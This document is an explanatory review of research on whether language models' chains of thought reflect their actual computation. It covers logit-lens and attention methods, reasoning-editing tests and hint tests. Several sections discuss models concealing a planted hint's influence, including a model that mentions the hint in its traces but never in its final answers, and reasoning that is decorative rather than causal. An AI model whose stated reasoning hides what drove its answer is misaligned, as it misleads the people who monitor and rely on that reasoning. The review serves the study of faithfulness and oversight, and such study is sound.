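# Logit Lens and Attention Analysis of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Open-Weight Language Models

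## How a language model writes and reads its own reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Models that write one tend to do better on hard problems. The text usually looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but researchers disagree about how often it really is one. When they can inspect a model's internals, they mostly study this question with two tools. The logit lens turns the state of any layer into a prediction over words, and attention analysis measures how much the model draws on earlier text, including its own reasoning, while it produces the answer.

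Suppose a language model is given this arithmetic problem: "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she make a day?" The model will typically write that 3 + 4 = 7, that 16 − 7 = 9 and that 9 × 2 = 18, and then answer 18 dollars. This raises the question of whether it needed to write the steps.

The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes 2 to 8 steps to solve. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, without writing out the steps, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The steps therefore helped that model a great deal on average, but the average doesn't show whether they helped on any particular problem. The model was also weak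 by later standards.

*Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) reports a stranger result for the egg problem itself. Its model, LLaDA, is a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right. LLaDA answered 14 when forced to answer at once and 18 when given a reasoning template. In one run with the template, it had filled in only the words "To determine" before it settled on 18, so the change didn't come from arithmetic written out in words. This is one example from an unusual kind of model, so it proves little, but it is a good reason to distinguish the written steps from the computation that goes on around them.

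### From tokens to a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all the models in this field are decoder-only transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In each run, called a forward pass, the model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

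Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). A layer doesn't replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result, a rule that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer computes. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Each layer has two parts. An attention block fetches information from other token positions, and a feedforward network then works on each position separately.

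After the last layer the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summing over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Here z(w) is the logit of token w. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 5 for "18", 3 for "20" and 1 for "14". Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely.

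Every layer adds to the same running vector, so a researcher can also apply the unembedding after an intermediate layer and see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

### Attention as a weighted read

Attention is the only way for one position to get information from another. Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector q(i). For every position j up to and including i, it has a key vector k(j) and a value vector v(j). The head gets all of these by multiplying the residual stream vectors from the layer below by learned matrices. The attention weight of position i on position j is then

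a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d), summing over all positions m ≤ i

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This is softmax again, applied to how well the query matches each key. The formula goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a last matrix writes the sum into the residual stream at position i.

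The weights are positive and add up to 1, so we can measure what fraction of the total falls on the question and what fraction on the reasoning, although a large weight on a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. Because m ≤ i, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the internal states at the question's positions are final before the model writes its first reasoning token.

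### Two routes to the answer

Call the question x, the reasoning tokens t and the answer tokens a. *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) splits the probability of the whole output into two products:

P(t, a | x) = Π P(t(i) | x, t(<i)) × Π P(a(j) | x, t, a(<j))

The left product covers the reasoning and the right one covers the answer. Each answer token depends on both x and t. When the model is about to write "18", its heads can attend to the 16, the 3, the 4 and the price in the question, and the layers can compute the result directly. The heads can also attend to "9 × 2 = 18" in the reasoning and copy the result. The formula allows any mixture of the two, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to use what it wrote. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses "bypass" to mean that the answer depends only weakly on the written reasoning.

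Reasoning can affect later computation through its text and through the vectors the model computes at each position. Once the model has written "9", that token becomes input that every later pass can use. The position of "9" also holds a vector at every layer, and these vectors contain information from everything before them, including the question. They could already encode 18 while the visible token is "9". Later tokens attend to these vectors, not to the word itself. The software stores the keys and values for each position in a KV cache (key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them, and Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Speedup* that the cache's contents are informative in their own right. They used the cache to decide when a model should reason at length and when briefly, which cut the number of tokens it wrote by up to 5.7 times with little loss of accuracy.

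*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning text as the only thing that carries a model's work from one step to the next. It compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word in each interval. That person may write in a shorthand that an onlooker misreads. In this account, the reasoning tokens are the board, and the model could recompute everything in the KV cache from the tokens.

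The model recomputes its vectors over the whole sequence, including the question, so removing the question changes the vectors at the reasoning positions even if the reasoning text stays exactly the same. Experiments that edit the text therefore test something different from experiments that edit the vectors.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave R1-32B the egg problem and planted a false step, 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of its reasoning. The model carried the error through to 10 eggs and 20 dollars, but then gave the correct final answer, 18. Across GSM8K problems with planted errors, the R1 models reached the right answer despite wrong reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted errors, this happened in under 2% of problems.

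When Phan and colleagues hid the question, R1-32B still recovered in 67% of cases, compared with 74% when the question was visible. They therefore reject the obvious explanation that the model ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. I think the result is weaker evidence against that explanation than it looks.

The corrupted reasoning still contained the 16, the 3, the 4 and the price, so the model had everything it needed to redo the calculation. In the worked examples it did so in the final answer, writing 3 + 4 = 7 before it reached 18. Hiding the question shows that the model can get the numbers from the reasoning, but not whether it uses the reasoning or the question when both are available.

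### Depth and step

A transformer's work on a problem fills a grid, with layers running up the side and token positions running along the bottom. Here is one for the egg problem, in an imaginary model with 40 layers:

| | End of question | "3 + 4 = 7" | "16 − 7 = 9" | "9 × 2 = 18" | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 40** | | "18" appears here: early step, late depth | | | |
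| **Layer 30** | | | | | |
| **Layer 20** | | | | | |
| **Layer 10** | | | | | "18" appears here: late step, early depth |

Depth is the layer within one forward pass, and step is the position in the written reasoning. A claim that a model "had the answer early" can refer to either. If 18 appears while the model is still writing its first line, the remaining lines may have been unnecessary. But if it appears at a low layer just before the answer, the model may have copied it from the line above, in which case the reasoning mattered a lot.

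The grid also explains why writing out steps can help. A head reads vectors from the layer just below its own, so information travels rightwards and upwards but never down. A result that first appears at layer 30 can reach later positions only from layer 31 on, which leaves ten layers to use it. But once the model has written "9", the next pass takes in that 9 at the bottom of the stack and can process it through all 40 layers. Levy and colleagues cite theoretical results that, at least for specific constructions, accumulated tokens formally increase what a transformer can compute. Problems too long to fit in one pass probably need written steps, while shorter ones may not.

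### What faithfulness means

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For a chain of thought, faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Faithfulness is separate from accuracy. A model can reach the right answer by a process that its reasoning misdescribes, or correctly describe a bad process that leads to a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness not to rely on human-provided correct answers, since wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones.

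Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which is different from faithfulness. People can't measure faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that doesn't match how the model made the prediction. That may be worse than having no explanation.

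Written reasoning may also be incomplete. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a formula gives each number from the ones before it. A program that writes out the sequence needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Similarly, "16 − 7 = 9" could be a true part of what the model did and still leave out most of it.

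Van Duijn and colleagues instead define faithfulness as the degree to which the stated reasoning is causally responsible for the output. Reasoning can meet either definition without meeting the other. The Catalan list is causally responsible for the answer 42 but doesn't describe the calculation. A model might also work out 7, 9 and 18 inside its layers and then write down those same steps, which would describe the calculation accurately but play no part in producing the answer. Most experiments measure causal use because they can test it by changing something, such as removing a step, and checking whether the answer changes. Their results are inconclusive evidence about faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

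Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short of the full computation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

### Why open weights

The logit lens needs the residual stream at each layer, and attention analysis needs the attention weights, both of which are inside the model. A company that offers a model only as an online service normally returns text, and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders can edit the prompt and see how the answer changes, but they can't see the model's internal values. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, record every vector and overwrite some of them to see what changes.

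The model families that researchers study most are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is too large for many academic groups, so they often use its distilled versions, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. These smaller models still write long chains of thought. R1-32B, the model in the egg example, is one of them.

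Results from one model family may not hold for another. When Phan and colleagues planted errors in GSM8K problems, the distilled R1 models openly corrected them in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than R1-32B, did so in 42.7%.

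## Tests that edit the prompt or the reasoning and watch the answer

Most of the evidence on whether models use their written reasoning comes from experiments that need no access to a model's internals. The researcher edits the prompt or the reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. Researchers who analyze layers and attention weights often cite these results as support, so it matters how reliable the results are.

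### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed four such tests and ran them on a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences each.

The early answering test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer immediately. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence out of four, the other three didn't change it. The test's score is the area above a curve that plots how often the early answer matches the final one against how much of the reasoning the model has seen. A score near 0 means the answer hardly ever depended on the reasoning. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on ARC-Easy,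 a set of grade-school science questions that the model got 96% right without any reasoning.

The second test adds a mistake to the reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. The assistant continued from the error, reached 6%, and picked 4.67% from a list of options that didn't include 6%. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as before, with 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for ARC-Easy.

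Lanham and colleagues' remaining tests address other ways in which reasoning could help. To test whether the model only needs the extra forward passes, they replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, a row of dots of up to the same length. Accuracy didn't improve over answering directly. They also tested whether the wording carries information that people can't see, by having another model paraphrase the start of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed. So when reasoning helped this model, it was probably because of the content.

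The scores don't track how much reasoning improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, but the early answering score was the second highest, at 0.26. The reasoning apparently changed many answers there, about as often for the worse as for the better.

The effect of reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On sums of controlled difficulty, reasoning mattered less when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A model that can already get the answer in one pass has little need for reasoning, so each score applies only to a particular model on a particular task.

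### Models that repair the edit

The assistant in those tests wrote four sentences, which rarely left room to revise its reasoning. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains before answering, often detect that something is wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, changed the text there in one of seven ways, and let the model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

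Most of the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

An unchanged answer in the mistake test can mean that the model ignored the planted error, which the test counts as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. It can also mean that the model read the error and rejected it, or that it followed the error and corrected only its final answer, as R1-32B did in the egg problem. When a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, a distilled R1 model wrote that the passage had nothing to do with its problem and resumed solving it. A classifier labelled about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning as expressing doubt. That share jumped after most of the edits and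 returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing did more consistent damage than any other edit, although it kept the content. It removed most phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Several models wrote chains about 60% shorter when the paraphrasing came early. Lanham and colleagues found no such harm in their short chains. The wording of a long chain seems to matter, probably because it affects whether the model keeps checking its work.

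The models could solve all of these problems, so recovery may have been easy. When von Recum and colleagues gave edited reasoning from the weakest model, R1-1.5B, to the much stronger QwQ-32B, QwQ solved 97% of the problems. When R1-1.5B continued QwQ's edited reasoning, it solved 67%, hardly more than the 65% it solved from its own reasoning. The result depended mostly on the ability of the model that continued the reasoning, and very little on which model had written the first 30%.

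In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted errors and deleted steps in the reasoning of eleven proprietary models. The overall faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest models scored 67% to 69% and the smallest 35% to 42%, whereas in 2023 faithfulness fell as model size increased. But each model was told to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another from scratch, so the score probably also measures how well a model follows that instruction.

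Saffarini also shows how much artificial text can distort a test. When the models were asked whether a piece of corrupted reasoning contained an error, they detected 4.1% of the errors, even with a hint. When the reasoning was written as a template of numbered steps, the apparent detection rate rose above 95%, because the models only had to detect a string that looked out of place.

### Planting a hint

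The hint test edits the prompt and leaves the reasoning alone. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in 2025. The researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues found that the cue was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of such cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

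In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Text hints changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count explained very little of the variation between models.

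The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Cases where the model switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

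Some of these switches may have happened by chance. The sixth hint only moved the planted answer to the top of the list, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row happened by chance, the hint didn't cause them, so the models had nothing to acknowledge. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%. Weak hints can therefore make a model look less honest than it is, though this correction is rough because the order of the options can have a real effect.

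Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases. The results were 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a keyword search backed by three AI judges, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.

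For the professor hint, the last two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. Nearly all the chains mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often didn't count the mention as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other, which seems inconsistent with *Lie to Me*'s description of the relative rankings as stable. Small differences between models on this test probably mean little.

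The result also depends on whether the researcher reads the reasoning trace or only the final response. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final responses. Someone who read only the responses would conclude that the model always hid the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. But a model that mentions a cue may still write other steps that played no part in its answer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025).

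### Removing one step at a time

The hint test gives one result for a whole response. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) point out that such tests can't show which steps the answer depended on. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, try to find out by splitting the reasoning into sentences and testing each one.

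They remove a sentence, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Then they show the question with one sentence alone. Step sufficiency is the share of sentences that recover the original answer in this way. They combine the two:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means the model needed almost every sentence and almost no sentence was enough on its own. Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks: film review sentiment, GSM8K maths, news topics, and medical, commonsense and science questions.

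On sentiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had 88.3% necessity and 1.6% sufficiency. Its score, necessity times one minus sufficiency, was 0.883 × 0.984 = 0.869. GPT-5.4 had 0.1% necessity and 98.2% sufficiency, for a score of practically zero. Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and GPT-5.4's decorative.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sufficiency | Score | Maths: necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
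|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 98.9% | 0.000 | 10.9% | 88.9% | 0.012 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.222 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| Six small models (0.8–8 billion parameters), average | 8% | 76% | 0.019 | 55% | 14% | 0.473 |

The model can still see the question in both tests, which makes low scores hard to interpret. One of the reviews reads "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 doesn't need any reasoning to call that negative, so it gives the same answer whether it sees one sentence of reasoning or all but one. If someone deletes "16 − 7 = 9" from the egg problem, a capable model can work it out again. An unchanged answer shows that the model could manage without the sentence, but not whether it used the sentence when it was there.

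A worse problem is that the high scores are hard to explain. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini, given the review, matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, and shuffling the sentences changed its answer in 91% of cases. These results would require the model to reverse its answer on almost every review for no apparent reason.

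It is much more likely that the scoring program found no readable answer in many of o4-mini's replies and counted these as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty report that a content filter on the service they used interfered with another o4-mini test on the same reviews. They also describe a parsing error that had exactly this effect on Claude Opus's results for news topics. Fixing it changed the model's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5% and its accuracy from 27% to 86%. Until someone checks o4-mini's raw replies, its score of 0.869 is poor evidence that it reasons step by step.

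DeepSeek-R1-32B's results are also somewhat suspect. Its 44% sufficiency on sentiment is below chance too, and its 91% necessity on maths is hard to reconcile with its 74% recovery rate after planted errors. A difference in method could explain part of that gap, since Phan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning and answer, whereas Basu and Chakraborty asked for an answer based on the sentences that were left. The averages for the small models look more believable, because their sentiment answers are well above chance and models of that size often can't do multi-step arithmetic in a single pass.

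Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes reasoning genuine. The evidence for this is weak. They count DeepSeek-R1-32B as trained this way, but it was distilled from R1's output. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as trained with reinforcement learning, and it has some of the lowest necessity figures in the study.

They also describe reasoning they call "scaffolding", which improves accuracy even though no particular step matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which got 96% of maths problems right with reasoning and 2% without, but scored only 1.4% on necessity. Without reasoning, Kimi also got only 3% right on sentiment, and 0% when they specified the answer format. These scores are again far below chance, so the direct prompts probably failed to produce usable answers. Scaffolding may well exist, but the 94-point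 gain on maths overstates its effect.

### Could redundant steps explain a low score?

Suppose a model writes the egg calculation and then checks it: "3 + 4 + 9 = 16, so 9 are left, and 9 × 2 = 18." Removing any one sentence still leaves enough to reach 18, so necessity is zero even if the model relied on the written steps throughout.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes to the sentiment of a film review, which is absurd.

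The reply reverses the inequality. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% implies at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to make necessity that low, as the egg calculation shows, because the second still leads to the answer when a deletion breaks the first. A thousand routes would hardly fit into GPT-5.4's chains, which averaged 6.9 sentences on this task. Because the question remains visible, the model always has one route that no deletion can remove.

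One of their own experiments suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote artificial reviews that held either a single cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Claude Opus had 3% necessity with a single cue and 35% with conflicting cues, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 8% to 28%. When cues conflict, removing one sentence can change the answer. A low score could therefore mean that the model ignores its reasoning, that the reasoning repeats itself, or that the question is easy.

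### When the tests disagree

GPT-OSS-120B came second of 12 models in Young's hint test, at 84.9%, but close to last in step removal. Both results are possible because a model's reasoning can openly state what influenced the answer even if the answer doesn't depend on any single sentence of that reasoning. Any claim that a model is faithful should therefore specify the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains from training on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others.

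Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied the disagreement in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They gave hints to five open-weight models and collected the chains that failed the hint test because they didn't mention the hint. For the three smaller models, these chains made up at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched. Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the failed chains.

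The filler-token test replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. Results varied widely. Qwen3-32B passed in 47 of 65 cases on one set of science questions when black squares marked the hinted answer. Llama-3.3-70B passed in 1 of 471 cases on the same questions when the hint was in the metadata.

Tutek and colleagues devised the other test in 2025. It makes the model unlearn a reasoning step through further training that lowers the step's probability while trying to leave everything else unchanged. The researcher then has the model answer the question without any reasoning. If the answer changes, the knowledge in the step presumably mattered. A chain passes if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. With the professor hint, Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed in 32 of 34 cases on those science questions, while Gemma-3-4B's passed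 in 0 of 83 on a set of general-knowledge questions.

The test is generous because a chain passes if unlearning just one step changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava chose Gemma's training settings so that unlearning left at least 95% of unrelated answers unchanged. If each of five steps had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 23% of chains would pass by accident. That rate is too low to explain 32 out of 34, but it could explain some of the lower results.

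The tests also measure different properties. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours B, and the model writes a plausible but wrong argument for B and then follows it. Removing the argument changes the answer, so the chain passes the filler-token test. However, the chain never mentions the professor. The reasoning helped to cause the answer, as van Duijn and colleagues require, but it isn't an accurate account in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

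Zaman and Srivastava regard many such omissions as incompleteness rather than misdescription, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a model. They also found, using causal mediation analysis, that chains which never mention the hint can still carry part of its effect. Their defence is fair when the missing influence is minor, but much weaker when the hint is what changed the answer.

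To separate incompleteness from real unfaithfulness, they sampled many chains for each question and measured faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n chains switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. With the metadata hint and the black squares, the smaller models mostly stayed flat. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an incomplete explanation will mention the hint sooner or later, whereas a truly unfaithful one won't.

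Faithful@k rises with k whenever the model has any chance of mentioning the hint. On a single try, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% to 20% of cases. At 18%, sixteen independent tries would produce at least one mention about 96% of the time. Gemma mentioned the metadata hint in 10 of 2,282 cases on one dataset, and sixteen tries at that rate would produce a mention only about 7% of the time. Repeated tries alone would therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. Faithful@k shows that the model can mention the hint, but it provides little evidence about why a particular chain didn't.

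The judge is another weakness. Zaman and Srivastava used the open model gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a chain credited the hint, and compared its labels with their own for 100 chains. The labels matched 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains the model marked as crediting the hint did so (precision), and it found only 31% of the chains that did (recall).

The judge's missed mentions could have caused honest chains to be counted as failures. To rule this out, they repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains that contained no hint words, and the overall pattern held. False mentions are a bigger threat to faithful@k. The judge wrongly flagged about 11% of the chains that didn't credit the hint as crediting it. If those errors were independent, sixteen such chains would include at least one false mention about 85% of the time, which is close to Gemma's score.

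Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they couldn't tell how much weight each test deserved, because they had no separate way to find out how the model actually reached its answers. One way to address this is to edit the model's internal state and its text on the same questions and compare the results. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does this to measure how far text edits overstate a model's reliance on its reasoning steps.

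## The logit lens and related ways of reading a layer

Editing the text can show whether an answer changes, but not what the model had already computed when it wrote a particular step. With open weights, a researcher can look for that in the residual stream. Its thousands of numbers aren't directly readable, so researchers translate them into words, most simply with the logit lens.

### Stopping the model early

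The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding. The method requires no training.

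nostalgebraist tried it on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The top tokens in the earliest layers were often nonsense. Higher up came words of the right part of speech, then better guesses, and the model's final choice often ranked high by the middle layers. The guesses didn't always improve steadily. After the words "model with 175", the top token was "million" at first and a comma at the end, while the real text continued with "billion".

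A toy model with two-dimensional vectors and no normalisation illustrates the calculation. Its vocabulary is "9", "18" and "32", whose unembedding rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The logit of a token is the dot product of its row and the state, so in state (2, 1) the logit of "18" is 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1.

| Layer | State | Logits of "9", "18", "32" | Probability of "9" | Probability of "18" | Probability of "32" |
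|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 2, 2, −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 1, 4, −1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Researchers often report answer commitment, the point from which a readout gives the final answer a probability above some threshold. In this model, commitment occurs at layer 3 with a threshold of 0.9 and at layer 2 with a threshold of 0.4.

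Normalisation also affects the probabilities. Llama and Qwen models divide each vector by its root mean square and then apply learned weights. The division alone would change the three probabilities of "18" to 0.33, 0.47 and 0.65. The order of the tokens would stay the same, but the model would no longer reach the 0.9 threshold. Ranks are therefore often safer to compare than probabilities.

### Why an unfinished vector makes sense

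The unembedding might not work on intermediate vectors, since it normally receives only the final one. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer rotate the vector before using it. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish.

Two features of ordinary transformers make this unlikely. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested part of this by moving the outputs of individual neurons to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

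Because the layers only add, a researcher can also look at one addition at a time. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the final state as

h(L) = h(0) + Σ (a(k) + m(k)), summing over layers k = 1 to L

where h(0) is the token's embedding, a(k) is the output of the attention block in layer k and m(k) is the output of its feedforward network. The logit lens uses the sum up to some layer. Direct logit attribution instead multiplies a single a(k) or m(k) by the unembedding, to find out how much that part raised or lowered each logit.

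In the toy model, layer 3 added (−1, 2). If its attention block added (0, 2) and its feedforward network added (−1, 0), then attention raised the logit of "18" by 2 and the feedforward network lowered the logit of "9" by 1. The logit lens would give 0.95 whichever part had contributed the 2. This difference matters for written reasoning because only attention can copy "18" from an earlier line.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes directly into the output, so it misses effects that pass through later layers. If layer 5 computes that 9 eggs are left, and layer 30 uses this to produce 18, the method does not count layer 5's contribution to the 18.

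### Where readouts go wrong

The logit lens works worst in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the problems that earlier work found: the statistics of the vectors differ more between layers that are further apart, the readouts favour some tokens regardless of the input, and the lens fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

A mismatch in coordinates can also produce a sensible but wrong word, which is harder for a researcher to notice than nonsense. Suppose an early layer of the toy model represents "18" along the first axis, and a later layer swaps the axes. The state (3, 0) then means "18", but the logit lens gives "9" a probability of 0.95.

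A word's absence from a layer's readout can also mislead. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the last layers. This seemed to fit a broader pattern in which GPT-2 discarded its input almost immediately. Commenters then suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output, which showed that the first "plasma" had stayed unusually well preserved at its own position, where the first analysis hadn't looked. Similarly, a model may have computed "18" even if it is missing from a layer's readout.

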